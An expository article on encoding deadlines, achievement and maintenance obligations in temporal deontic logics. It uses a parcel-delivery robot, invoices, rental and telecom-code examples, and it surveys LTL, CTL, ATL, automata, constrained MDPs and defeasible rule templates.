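# Deadlines, achievement obligations and maintenance obligations in temporal norm encodings

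## What does it mean for a duty to have a time limit?

A timed obligation is a duty that depends on when something happens as well as on whether it happens. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, give examples: bills due before the end of the month, library books due back by a certain date, and products that a supplier must deliver within ten working days. Logicians describe such duties by combining deontic logic, which covers obligation, permission and prohibition, with temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. The aim is an encoding, a formula or small machine that lets a computer decide from a record of events whether anyone has broken the rule. Researchers have built encodings to check business processes against regulations, to track duties over hospital records and, more recently, to train software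 agents that lose points when they break a rule.

### A robot with three duties

A robot carries a chilled parcel from a depot to an office on a borrowed trolley. From the moment it picks up the parcel, it has three duties: to deliver the parcel before the office closes, to keep the parcel cold until delivery, and to return the trolley at some time. Here is one run of eight steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
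|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | pickup, cold | cold | cold | cold | cold, delivery | closing | trolley back |

On this run the robot meets all three duties. If instead the lid works loose and the parcel is warm at step 3, the robot breaks the cold duty at that step, and chilling the parcel again at step 4 does not undo the violation. If the parcel stays cold but reaches the night porter only at step 7, the robot breaks the delivery duty at step 6, when the office closes. Leaving the trolley out at step 7 does not break the trolley duty, because the robot may still bring the trolley back at any later step.

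### Four kinds of obligation

A norm is a rule that defines ideal behaviour, which actual behaviour may fall short of. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give an ethical, a social and a legal example: one ought to help an injured person, stay in the right lane when not passing, and stop at a red light. Governatori (2014) points out in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* that an obligation differs from other constraints on a process because the process can violate it and still continue.

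Encoding a timed norm requires a trigger, a deadline and a content. The *trigger*, β, is the condition that brings the obligation into force; for the robot it is the pickup. The *deadline*, δ, is the event or time that ends the period in which the agent must fulfil or maintain the obligation. The *content*, α, is what the agent must bring about or preserve. "Deadline" is a slightly odd word for the cold duty, where δ is the delivery, because delivery releases the robot from the duty and carries no penalty.

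A *punctual obligation* requires α at the moment the trigger holds. An *achievement obligation* requires α at least once between trigger and deadline, and a *maintenance obligation* requires α at every moment from trigger to deadline. An *eventual obligation* is an achievement obligation with no deadline, like the robot's duty to return the trolley. Under an Australian telecommunications code that Governatori cites, a supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone (a punctual obligation), and within two working days if it comes by email (an achievement obligation).

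Governatori's formal definitions of achievement and maintenance obligations are close. Both kinds are in force over an unbroken stretch of steps, from n to m. The agent violates an achievement obligation if α fails to hold at *every* step k with n ≤ k ≤ m (leaving aside duties that may be fulfilled in advance), and a maintenance obligation if α fails to hold at *some* such k. However, definitions in the literature differ slightly on whether fulfilling an achievement obligation at the deadline itself is soon enough. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) counts the obligation as satisfied if α holds at some step from the trigger onwards and the deadline holds at no earlier step, so a parcel that arrives exactly as the office closes is on time. The same parcel is late under the formula used in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and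 Tulcan, 2024).

Most prohibitions are maintenance obligations, because forbidding something requires it to stay absent. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, discuss a rule that Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution. Refusing to lend once does not discharge this rule, whereas one payment discharges a debt. They conclude that a prohibition over a period of time is not an obligation to refrain. That follows only if every obligation is an achievement obligation, since a single moment of compliance does not discharge a maintenance obligation either. The prohibitions that are not maintenance obligations are punctual, meaning they bind only at the moment their condition holds. For example, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) forbid a simulated merchant to extract wood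 when it stands at a tree, and each arrival at a tree triggers the ban again.

### Events and clocks

The closing of the office is an *event deadline*. A rule to deliver within ten steps of pickup would have a *clock deadline*, an amount of time counted from the trigger. Governatori and colleagues contrast paying within 30 days of receiving an invoice with finishing work before dinner without knowing exactly when dinner will be. The event need not be related to the time of day. In Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave an agent the duty to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, a deadline the agent can bring nearer or delay by how it plays.

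A clock deadline will arrive if the run goes on long enough, while an event may never happen. Each triggering action also sets its own clock deadline. Fornara and colleagues formalise a norm that requires drivers who enter Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay 6 euro within 24 hours. Two cars that enter an hour apart have deadlines an hour apart, whereas a single closing time ends the period for every parcel addressed to the office. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) therefore stores each deadline as a number of time units after the end of the triggering action.

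Clocks can be reduced to events. When a car enters the zone, the Milan rule computes the end time and creates a "time event" for it. After that, the rule only has to check whether the payment or the time event comes first. The reduction needs something that keeps count, with a separate count for each car in the zone.

### Traces and temporal formulas

A *trace* is the sequence of sets of facts true at each step of a run. The table above is a trace, and its step 5 is the set {cold, delivery}. A *prefix* is the beginning of a trace up to some step. For example, steps 0 to 3 form a prefix in which the robot has the parcel but has not yet delivered it. Anyone watching a running system sees only a prefix, and Bollig (2026) stresses in *Runtime Verification* that the verdict may therefore remain open.

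Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not" that describe how a trace continues. The examples below are evaluated at the pickup, step 1 of the robot's trace.

| Operator | Meaning | Example at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| next, ◯φ | φ holds at the next step | ◯cold is true (step 2) |
| eventually, ♢φ | φ holds now or at some later step | ♢trolley back is true (step 7) |
| always, □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | □cold is false (step 6) |
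| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | cold U delivery is true |
| release, φ R ψ | ψ holds up to and including the step where φ first holds | delivery R cold is true (steps 1 to 5) |

Until and release differ when the parcel never arrives, because "cold until delivery" is then false even if the parcel stays cold. *Time to Reason* (2026) explains that if the releasing condition never occurs, release requires only that the other condition hold throughout the trace. A robot that circles the building forever while keeping the parcel cold therefore satisfies "delivery releases cold" but fails "cold until delivery". Release fits the cold duty better because the promise to deliver is separate.

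None of these operators measures time. When time runs in steps, one can count them by repeating "next". Bollig writes X with a superscript D, meaning D copies of "next", for "after D steps". For real-valued times, metric temporal logic attaches an interval to the operator, so "eventually" with the interval [0,10] means "within ten time units". This precision makes the logic harder to analyse, as Srivathsan and Vishwanath (2026) explain in *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic*. Over infinite runs, no algorithm can decide for every formula of this logic whether some run satisfies it. The problem becomes decidable, though still computationally hard (EXPSPACE-complete), if one bans intervals that consist of a single point, such as [2,2]. The ban allows "within ten minutes" but rules out "exactly ten minutes later".

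In LTL, traces are infinite. LTLf uses the same syntax for finite traces, which *Time to Reason* considers more natural for planning and for analysing business processes. According to *NeuroSTAR* (2026), "always φ" then means that φ holds "during the trace". This change can determine whether a requirement is satisfiable. Suppose φ must hold now and, whenever φ holds, it must fail at the next step and hold again at the one after. An infinite trace that alternates between φ and not-φ satisfies this requirement, but no finite trace does, because the last φ would need two more steps after it. Finite traces also require a choice about what "next" means at the last step. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong version, which is false there, from a weak version, which is true.

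The choice of logic affects the robot's trolley duty most. If the run ends for good at step 6, "eventually trolley back" is false in LTLf. In LTL, the same seven steps are only a prefix of an infinite run, so they don't determine whether the formula is true.

### Automata, rewards and budgets

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. It has an input alphabet, a starting state, a set of final states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in a final state after the last step. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. LTL formulas need Büchi automata, which work on infinite traces.

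A DFA that detects breaches of the cold duty needs three states: *idle*, *carrying* and *breached*. It starts in idle, and breached is its only final state. Picking up a cold parcel moves it from idle to carrying, and picking up a warm one moves it from idle to breached. From carrying, a warm step leads to breached, a cold step with delivery leads back to idle, and any other cold step changes nothing. No input leads out of breached. On the robot's trace, the DFA enters carrying at step 1, returns to idle at step 5 and stays there. If the parcel were warm at step 3, the DFA would enter breached at that step.

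The agents that such automata supervise often learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error with numerical rewards. The standard model of their environment is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability Pr(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R for each transition. A *labelled* MDP also attaches to each state the facts true in it, so that every run produces a trace. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step t is

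G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

and R_t is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite.

The robot is in the lobby with its parcel. Taking the lift gets it to the office with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the lobby. Delivery on arrival earns 10 points and ends the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and the policy "always take the lift", the value V of being in the lobby satisfies V = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 9.89. Penalties are discounted in the same way. At step 0, a penalty of 10 for a warm parcel at step 3 counts as 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3, and the same penalty for a missed delivery at step 6 counts as about 5.3.

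When rewards and penalties go into one sum, the agent can trade them against each other. A *constrained* MDP keeps them separate. In the version that *SGPC* (2026) uses for safe reinforcement learning, the MDP has a cost function c and a cost limit d, and the agent seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected discounted cost stays within d.

Such a budget limits the average cost. Suppose each spoiled parcel costs 1, the budget is 0.1 per trip, and there is no discounting. A sunny route earns 10 points and spoils the parcel with probability 0.2; a shaded route earns 8 and never spoils it. The robot's best policy within the budget is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin, which earns 9 points on average at an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so one parcel in ten still spoils. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement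 Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

### When a breach shows

Penalties and costs both depend on someone being able to tell when a breach has occurred. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, give a hospital example. A doctor must sign a diagnostic report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. If the report is unsigned, the obligation is "not satisfied" until the 12 hours have passed and "violated" after that. The doctor must also share a treatment plan after the laboratory results are ready, but the rules set no deadline for this, so under the paper's definitions the obligation can never be violated, however long the patient waits. Fornara and colleagues accept the same consequence for their own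 norms and add that such an obligation gives no incentive to act.

The robot's duties divide in the same way. A breach of "keep it cold" shows at the first warm step. A breach of "deliver before closing" shows only at closing, even if a wrong turn at step 2 had already made it impossible for the robot to arrive in time. A breach of "return the trolley some time" never shows while the run continues, because at every step the robot could still return it later.

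## How does deontic logic express an obligation with a deadline?

"The robot must deliver before the office closes" involves both the time by which the delivery has to happen and the time during which the robot has the duty. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, calls these the *reference time* and the *validity time* of an obligation, and blames a lot of confusion on the failure to separate them. The sentence is ambiguous because "before the office closes" can describe either time. It may mean that the robot has a duty now, at pickup, to deliver before closing, that the duty itself lasts until closing, or both.

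Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, started from software agents that keep an agenda, which is a set of deontic temporal constraints. Their logic, built on a logic of actions, can express that the agent must act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically. Dignum later worked with Broersen and others on a more abstract definition that leaves out actions and describes only which facts must become true.

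### A formula for "before closing"

LTL describes a single trace, but an agent deciding what to do faces many possible traces. These encodings therefore use *computation tree logic* (CTL), in which a state can have several futures. CTL puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator: E for "in at least one future" and A for "in every future". While the robot waits for the lift, E♢delivery is true if the robot can still reach the office, and A♢delivery is true only if it will get there whatever happens.

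The deontic part is a single marker, Viol, which is true in the states where the agent is in violation. The idea of defining obligation through violation goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson in the 1950s. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, write O(α ≤ δ) for the duty to achieve α before δ (their own letter for the content is ρ). Leaving aside for a moment who brings α about, their definition is

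O(α ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬α U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

The part δ ∧ ¬Viol describes a moment at which the office closes and the robot is not in violation. The part ¬α U (δ ∧ ¬Viol) describes a future that reaches such a moment with no delivery at any earlier step. E means that at least one such future exists, and the symbol ¬ in front negates this. The whole formula therefore means that there is no possible future in which the office closes without an earlier delivery and the robot is not in violation.

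The formula does not force the robot to deliver, but it makes Viol true at step 6 in a future where the office closes at that step and the parcel is still on the trolley. If the parcel arrives at step 5 instead, the formula places no constraint on Viol.

With this formula, a parcel that arrives exactly at closing is late. Dignum and colleagues use E_aα, "agent a sees to it that α", in place of α, and they assume that seeing to something takes one step. A robot that begins the handover one step before closing is therefore on time, and no agent can meet a deadline that has already arrived. E_a is mainly there to make duties personal. In their example, someone fails to write the introduction to a paper as required, and a co-author writes it instead. The first person has still not fulfilled their duty, even though the introduction exists.

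These definitions assume that time runs in discrete steps. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that they do not solve the problems that continuous time raises. In continuous time, actions have duration, so E_a needs a new definition. But Dignum and colleagues point out that one can then establish a violation before the deadline, once too little time remains to comply.

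### What follows from the definition

Some duties follow logically from others. If the robot must hand over the parcel with its customs form before closing, then it must hand over the parcel before closing. In general, weakening α preserves the duty. Making the deadline condition more specific also preserves it. If the robot must deliver before the office closes, then it must deliver before the office closes for the holidays, since every holiday closing is a closing.

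Weakening allows the odd inference that someone who must deliver a parcel must also deliver it or throw it in the canal. This is a timed version of an old puzzle by the philosopher Alf Ross, in which someone who must send a letter must apparently also send it or burn it. The inference is less harmful than it looks, because the original duty remains in force and throwing the parcel in the canal does not satisfy it.

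Two duties with the same deadline do not merge into one. Suppose the robot must be at the front desk at some time before closing and in the mailroom at some time before closing. It can visit one after the other, whereas a merged duty would require it to be in both places at once. Duties also do not chain, as Broersen notes for a later version of the operator. Suppose the robot must scan the parcel before delivering it and deliver it before closing. If it delivers the parcel unscanned, it is in violation at delivery. This does not imply a violation at closing, so there is no derived duty to scan before closing.

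The definition also implies that the duty lasts until the robot delivers, although the formula mentions only the time of the delivery. Suppose the duty is in force at step 2 and the robot does not deliver at that step. If the duty lapsed at step 3, some future starting there would reach closing with no delivery and no violation. Adding step 2 to the start of that future would give a future from step 2 that also reaches closing with no delivery and no violation, which the duty at step 2 rules out. So the duty is still in force at step 3, and the same argument applies to each later step until the robot delivers.

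This argument doesn't depend on the office still being open, so the duty here continues after a missed deadline, which is not always the intended effect of a rule. Broersen's 2006 version counts only the first time δ comes true, so the duty lasts until delivery or closing, whichever is earlier. With this change, the inference about holidays no longer holds. A robot that misses an ordinary Monday closing is in violation on Monday, but this implies nothing about the holiday closing on Friday.

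### Deadlines that never come

Suppose the office never closes. Then no future contains a closing, so no future contains a closing without a violation, and O(α ≤ δ) is true whatever α is. The robot is obliged to deliver the parcel before closing, but it is equally obliged to do anything else before closing. Dignum and colleagues call such obligations *void* because the deadline never occurs, so non-compliance is never evaluated.

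An obligation whose deadline never arrives can be read in two ways. Under the *weak* reading, nobody can have such an obligation, so nothing is violated. Under the *strong* reading, the deadline was badly chosen and α must still happen at some point, however far in the future. For a robot in an office that never closes, the strong reading turns the delivery duty into an eventual obligation, like the duty to return the trolley.

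Broersen argues that an obligation with no deadline, such as to stop smoking at some time in the future, is hardly an obligation, because nobody can violate it and most deontic logicians would agree that an obligation must be possible to violate.

Broersen takes two objections seriously. Someone who must return a library book some day violates that duty by burning the book. A designer may also require an agent to divide its attention fairly among its goals in the long run, and the design may fail to meet that requirement. Broersen replies that a smoker has no comparable way to destroy the possibility of stopping, and that the duty to return a book is surely more than a duty not to burn it. In the trolley example, both sides are partly right. The robot visibly breaks its duty at a definite step if it pushes the trolley into the canal, but not if it leaves the trolley in the corridor for a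 year, which is the case the norm was meant to address.

Void obligations matter most when the agent can influence the deadline. Dutch traffic rules require drivers to signal before they turn off, and a driver can comply by never turning. A robot that must deliver before it next docks at its charger can comply by staying away from the charger, at least while the battery lasts. Broersen calls such duties *temporal order obligations* and uses *deadline* only for conditions that the agent cannot postpone forever. One way to ensure this is to add a formula stating that δ becomes true after exactly n steps.

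In maintenance obligations, it is harmless that a deadline that never arrives produces no violation. Broersen defines the duty to keep φ true until ψ as the duty to achieve ψ before φ fails. For the robot, "keep the parcel cold until delivery" becomes "deliver the parcel before it gets warm". If the parcel never gets warm, the deadline never arrives and there is no violation. The LTL formula "delivery releases cold" gives the same result.

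### Obligatory because it happens anyway

The simple operator's second flaw is that it makes an outcome obligatory merely because it is inevitable. Suppose the robot's left wheel is bent, so that in every future the robot scratches the lift door before closing time. Then no future reaches closing without a scratch, so O(scratch ≤ closing) is true and the robot has a duty to scratch the door. Likewise, if a parcel is already on the recipient's desk, the operator produces a duty to have it there.

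Dignum and colleagues trace this to a missing half of the definition. It requires a violation whenever the agent fails, but it does not require that violations occur *only* when the agent fails. They call the missing half a causal link, and their second definition supplies it by describing success as well as failure. O(α ≤ δ) now holds if every future meets these conditions:

- δ occurs at some later step, and until its first occurrence there is no violation.
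- Either the agent sees to α before that step, and from then on there is never a violation, or the agent does not, and from δ onwards there is always a violation.

The definition excludes void obligations. If some future contains no closing, the robot has no delivery duty. This follows the first of their alternatives, and it is no stricter with a robot that waits, because having no duty leaves the robot as free to wait as having a void one.

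The scratched door is a harder case, and the new success conditions solve it only in part because they never require that the agent could have failed. If the robot commits some violation after the scratch, the conditions fail and the spurious duty disappears. But suppose the office is certain to close and the robot, apart from its wheel, does nothing wrong. Every future then contains a scratch followed by no violations, which satisfies the success condition, so the robot still has a duty to scratch the door.

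Broersen adds that requirement. The 2006 operator uses *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. It also has a specific penalty, ξ, in place of the general marker Viol. The agent must achieve α before δ, under penalty ξ, if it has no strategy that leads to δ without α and without ξ. If ξ is a contradiction, and so a penalty that can never occur, the formula is true only if the agent has no strategy for reaching δ without α. Broersen's *deliberate* obligation combines the ordinary obligation with the negation of this version of the formula, so it holds only if the agent has some way of failing.

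A robot that cannot avoid scratching the door therefore has no duty to scratch it. The same requirement rules out void duties, since an agent that cannot reach closing cannot fail to deliver before closing. Broersen offers a further condition, in the spirit of Kant's "ought implies can", that the agent must have a strategy for achieving α before δ. Without this condition, a robot whose parcel has fallen into the canal still has a duty to deliver it and is certain to violate that duty at closing.

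### Several deadlines at once

A robot usually has more than one duty, and a single Viol marker for each agent cannot show which duty was violated. Under the causal definition, timely delivery requires that the robot never be in violation again. If it delivers on Monday but misses a delivery on Tuesday, the formula for Monday's duty becomes false in retrospect. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) raises this objection to the earlier CTL approach, using the example of a tenant who must pay rent every month regardless of what happened the month before.

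Dignum and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. One remedy is to give every obligation its own uniquely labelled violation marker, but then a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying for any conference would have unrelated markers, and the conflict between them would no longer appear in the logic. Dignum and colleagues suggested giving violations the same parameters as obligations (who, what, by when), and observed that violations would then become modal operators themselves.

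Mellema and Dignum use a violation operator that records which agent violated which norm, when, by doing or omitting what, and since when the duty had been running. They decide whether an omission is a violation by counting deadlines, actions and earlier violations. If two deadlines have passed since the duty began and the agent has acted only once, with no violation recorded, the second deadline produces a violation. An agent that acts twice before the first deadline has met both, like a tenant who pays two months' rent in advance. Because each violation has its own label, it can also trigger another norm. In their example, someone who litters in a plaza must pick up the litter before leaving or pay a fine, and each new piece of litter starts the process again.

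Mellema and Dignum's obligation operator, like their causal one, requires that every future reach the deadline and that no new violation of the same norm occur before then. They acknowledge that, because of the second condition, nobody can have two obligations under one norm with different deadlines at the same time. A tenant has no duty to pay June's rent until the deadline for May has passed or the tenant has paid for May. If a robot picks up one parcel due on Monday and another due on Tuesday under the same delivery norm, it has only Monday's duty on Monday morning, because it could violate the norm that evening, before Tuesday's deadline. Mellema and Dignum describe the result as a logic of the obligations that are currently "relevant". That may be enough for charging penalties, but a robot planning its route on Monday would benefit from knowing about Tuesday's delivery too.

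Their logic also does not allow α to be weakened, which they regret. For example, a duty to deliver the parcel and obtain a signature does not imply a duty to deliver the parcel.

### Carrying a duty forward

With the simple operator, an unfulfilled duty persists by definition. Persistence is much harder to obtain in logics that apply a general operator O, "it is obligatory that", to temporal formulas such as "eventually delivery". Suppose that at step 4 the robot must deliver at step 4, 5 or 6, and it does not deliver then. At step 5 it should still have a duty to deliver at step 5 or 6. Broersen and Brunel studied when this *propagation* of duties holds.

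The analysis begins with a product of temporal and deontic logic, in which something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal history, meaning every course of events in which all goes as it should. Suppose a robot must make a delivery by step 6. At step 4, every ideal history contains a delivery at step 4, 5 or 6, but some contain one at step 4 and none later. If the same histories still count as ideal at step 5, they don't all contain a delivery at step 5 or 6, so the robot's duty disappears because it didn't deliver at step 4.

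They repair this by considering only ideal histories that share the past of the actual one. In the actual past there was no delivery at step 4, so histories with an early delivery are excluded. Every remaining history contains a delivery at step 5 or 6, and the duty carries over. The repair works as long as the agent violates no duty about the present moment. If the parcel is warm at step 3, no ideal history shares that past, because the parcel stays cold in all of them. The standard of comparison then becomes the best histories still available, which are at a lower level of ideality, and the delivery duty is no longer sure to propagate.

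The repair also gives up a principle called *no learning*. Under this principle, whatever will be obligatory at the next step is already obligatory now, as something to do at the next step. But the robot must deliver at step 5 or 6 once it reaches step 5, and it had no such duty at step 4, since delivering at step 4 would have been enough.

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, keep the principle and obtain propagation by other means. Their logic, DeoTEL, belongs to answer set programming, a style of rule-based programming in which a rule may apply by default, as long as there is no evidence against it. They do not apply O to temporal formulas to express timed duties. Instead they introduce a *repeater*, an atom that carries a formula from one step to the next. Two rules govern it. Whenever the repeater is in force, its formula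 holds. And if it is in force now, none of its stopping conditions holds, and nothing cancels it at the next step, then it is in force at the next step as well. Both kinds of duty come from this one template, with the stopping conditions as subscripts:

Achievement: Rep_{δ,α}((δ ∨ α) → Oα)

Maintenance: Rep_{δ}(Oα)

The maintenance repeater produces a punctual obligation to make α true at every step up to and including the deadline δ. The achievement repeater contains a conditional, so it produces a punctual obligation only when α happens or the deadline arrives. The agent fulfils a punctual obligation if α is true at that step and violates it otherwise. In the following example, the robot picks up a parcel at step 1, the parcel is warm at step 3, and the robot delivers it after closing.

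| Step | Facts | Delivery duty | Cold duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pickup, cold | waiting | met |
| 2 | cold | waiting | met |
| 3 | warm | waiting | violated |
| 4 | cold | waiting | met |
| 5 | cold | waiting | met |
| 6 | cold, closing | violated | met |
| 7 | cold, delivery | ended | met |

The cold duty continues after the violation at step 3, so a second warm step would count as a second violation. The delivery duty produces exactly one verdict, as Soldà and colleagues intended. They object to applying O to a whole temporal formula because a duty to pay by January then entails a duty to pay by any later date. An agent that misses January may go on to violate any number of duties that nobody stated, which makes it impossible to count violations. The simple operator for O(α ≤ δ) permits much the same inference when it moves from closings to holiday closings. That inference may be acceptable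 in logic, but a system that penalizes a robot for each violation would penalize it several times for one late parcel. Soldà and colleagues accept that their logic therefore derives fewer timed duties from others.

Repeaters also make duties easy to cancel. If the recipient withdraws the order at step 4, a rule can cancel the delivery duty, so there is no verdict at closing. Repeaters do not help with duties whose deadline never comes. In an office that never closes, the delivery repeater stays in force forever and produces no obligation until the robot delivers, when it produces one that the robot has just fulfilled.

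The main example in the DeoTEL paper shows how delay can make duties of different kinds conflict. Someone who tests positive for an infection must stay in quarantine until a negative test (maintenance). If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report that they are in quarantine before the negative test (achievement). While they are breaking quarantine, they must not report that they are in it (punctual). A person who puts off the report, leaves the house and then tests negative while still out must both report and not report at that moment. Standard deontic logic treats this pair of duties as a contradiction, from which everything follows. DeoTEL accepts the pair once it is a fact that the person did or did not report, since one of the two duties is then violated.

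Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes the general problem impractical to solve for large rule sets. Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment that covers all their examples and translates into LTL formulas of polynomial size. For this fragment, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

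## What remains of an obligation after its deadline?

If the robot reaches the office after closing, it may still have to hand over the parcel, or the delivery may have become pointless. The first operator of Dignum and colleagues always keeps a missed duty in force, while Broersen's 2006 version always ends it. Contracts contain both kinds of duty, so Governatori and colleagues let whoever encodes a deadline specify whether the duty continues after it.

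### Nine types of deadline

Their typology has four parameters: achievement or maintenance, obligation or permission, with or without an explicit sanction, and persistent or not after the deadline. Nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. Permissions and maintenance obligations end at their deadline by definition, which rules out the six combinations in which they persist. A seventh fails because nobody can be punished for not using a permission to do something once, such as a customer's right to return a product within 30 days. Only achievement obligations can therefore be either persistent or not.

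Without an explicit sanction, the only penalty for lateness may be that the obligation no longer serves its purpose. Guests who must arrive before dinner, for example, miss the meal if they are late. Some deadlines involve no duty. A traveller must catch the last train to Rome at 22:05 only because he wants to get there. Governatori and colleagues observe that many deadlines mix duty with this kind of practical necessity.

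### Rules for invoices, cakes and bank accounts

The typology comes with rule templates in a *defeasible* logic, where a rule holds by default and a stronger rule can override it. This lets the logic tell an exception from a violation. Each statement carries the time or interval for which it holds, so OBL α:[t, max] means that α is obligatory from t until the end of time. The arrow ⇒ marks a default rule. The arrow ⇝ marks a *defeater*, which blocks a conclusion without proving anything itself. In the letters used so far, with r as the name of the norm and σ as something the violator strongly dislikes, the templates for a persistent achievement obligation are:

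| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | The trigger starts the duty, with no end date | β:t ⇒ OBL α:[t, max] |
| Terminate | Fulfilment stops the duty from the next moment | OBL α:t, α:t ⇝ ¬OBL α:[t+1, max] |
| Violate | A duty still in force at the deadline is violated | δ:t, OBL α:t ⇒ viol(r):t |
| Sanction | The violation starts a new duty | viol(r):t ⇒ OBL σ:[t, max] |

Taken literally, the original terminate rule blocks the duty only at t+1, so the duty would return a day later. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) extends the block to every later moment, as in the table.

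Suppose a customer receives an invoice on 1 March and must pay within 30 days or owe a fine. If the customer pays on 21 March, the duty stops on 22 March and can no longer be violated. If the customer doesn't pay, the duty is still in force on 1 April, the first day after the 30 days, so the violate rule applies and from that day the customer owes both the invoice and the fine. Paying the invoice on 5 April ends the original duty but leaves the violation and the fine in place. A payment on 1 April is also late, because fulfilment stops the duty only from the next moment.

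A wedding cake needs a different initiate rule, because the guests have no use for it after the party:

β:t, δ:t_δ ⇒ OBL α:[t, t_δ]

If a couple orders the cake on 1 June for a wedding on 13 June, the baker's duty to deliver it lasts from the day of the order to the day of the wedding. If no cake arrives, the baker is in violation on 13 June and has no duty to deliver on 14 June. The sanction cancels the couple's duty to pay from 14 June rather than creating a new duty for the baker, so the sanction rule must outrank the rule that created the duty to pay.

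The new initiate rule computes the interval from the wedding date. A robot that doesn't know when the office will close can't compute it this way. Governatori and colleagues mention an alternative that would suit the robot better, which keeps the open-ended initiate rule and changes the terminate rule so that the office's closing also ends the duty.

Their third example is a maintenance obligation. A customer who opens an account on 1 March must keep a positive balance for 30 days, or the bank blocks the account. The duty runs from 1 to 31 March and needs no terminate rule, since one good day does not discharge it. The violate rule becomes

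OBL α:t, ¬α:t ⇒ viol(r):t

If the balance is negative from 21 to 31 March, the first violation falls on 21 March and the bank blocks the account that day. The rule also yields a violation on each of the next ten days, but these have no further effect because the account is already blocked. If the sanction were a fine, the logic would derive the same statement, "the customer must pay the fine", eleven times, and the template could not represent the difference between eleven fines and one.

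In this example the duty remains in force after its first violation but ends at its deadline. When an invoice goes unpaid, the violation occurs at the deadline, so it is easy to confuse remaining in force after a violation with remaining in force after a deadline. Governatori later introduced the word *perdurant* for an obligation that remains in force after a violation.

An obligation that a permission suspended may return when the permission ends. Suppose a bank lets customers overdraw for at most 30 consecutive days and charges 10% interest after that. If the balance turns negative on 1 March, the permission lasts until 31 March. From 1 April, each day with a negative balance violates the obligation, and the customer owes interest for that day.

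### When late compliance still counts

Achievement obligations that persist after their deadlines seem to be much more common than those that lapse. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues found none that lapsed at its deadline in the rental agreement for a yacht berth at a marina. Governatori's encoding of the complaints section of the Australian telecommunications code contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, of which only five are marked as non-perdurant. For example, a supplier that fails to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days has violated the code and must still acknowledge the complaint.

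This evidence comes from two documents, which overlapping groups of researchers encoded. Both deal largely with payments and replies, which keep most of their value when late. The wording of a clause also may not determine its type. The marina researchers found that some clauses had several possible representations with different legal meanings, including the one that renews the contract automatically unless one party withdraws.

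The type of obligation determines whether the night porter's signature at step 7 affects the robot's delivery duty. If the duty persists after closing, the signature ends it, and a robot that turns back to the depot at step 6 still has to deliver the parcel. If the duty lapses at closing, the robot gains nothing by going on. Some encodings, including some violation automata, keep no record of the parcel after closing, so they treat the duty as lapsed regardless of the contract's terms.

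### Fines with deadlines of their own

The sanction template sets no deadline for the fine, so the duty to pay it is an eventual obligation, which the customer can put off forever without a further violation. Governatori and colleagues note that legislators may need further deadlines to enforce sanctions, and that this produces a "cascade" of obligations. If the fine is due by 15 April, missing that date may trigger a surcharge, which needs its own due date.

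Each duty in the cascade also needs a type. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) criticises an encoding that treats a compensation as a maintenance obligation when the legal text suggests an achievement obligation. Under that encoding, someone who must pay a fine once would have to be paying it at every moment.

Governatori writes a cascade as a *reparation chain*, c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ c₃, in which c₁ is obligatory, c₂ becomes obligatory if the agent violates c₁, and c₃ becomes obligatory if the agent also violates c₂. In one of his examples, a restaurant with a licence to sell alcohol must keep the licence on display (maintenance) or else pay a fine (achievement). A violated obligation is *compensated* if the agent has met, or in turn compensated for, every duty in its compensation. A run is *weakly compliant* if the agent has compensated for every violation.

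Under this definition, a customer who misses the invoice and the fine but pays the surcharge is weakly compliant. Governatori also describes a stricter version, in which the same customer remains non-compliant because compensating for a missed compensation does not repair the original violation.

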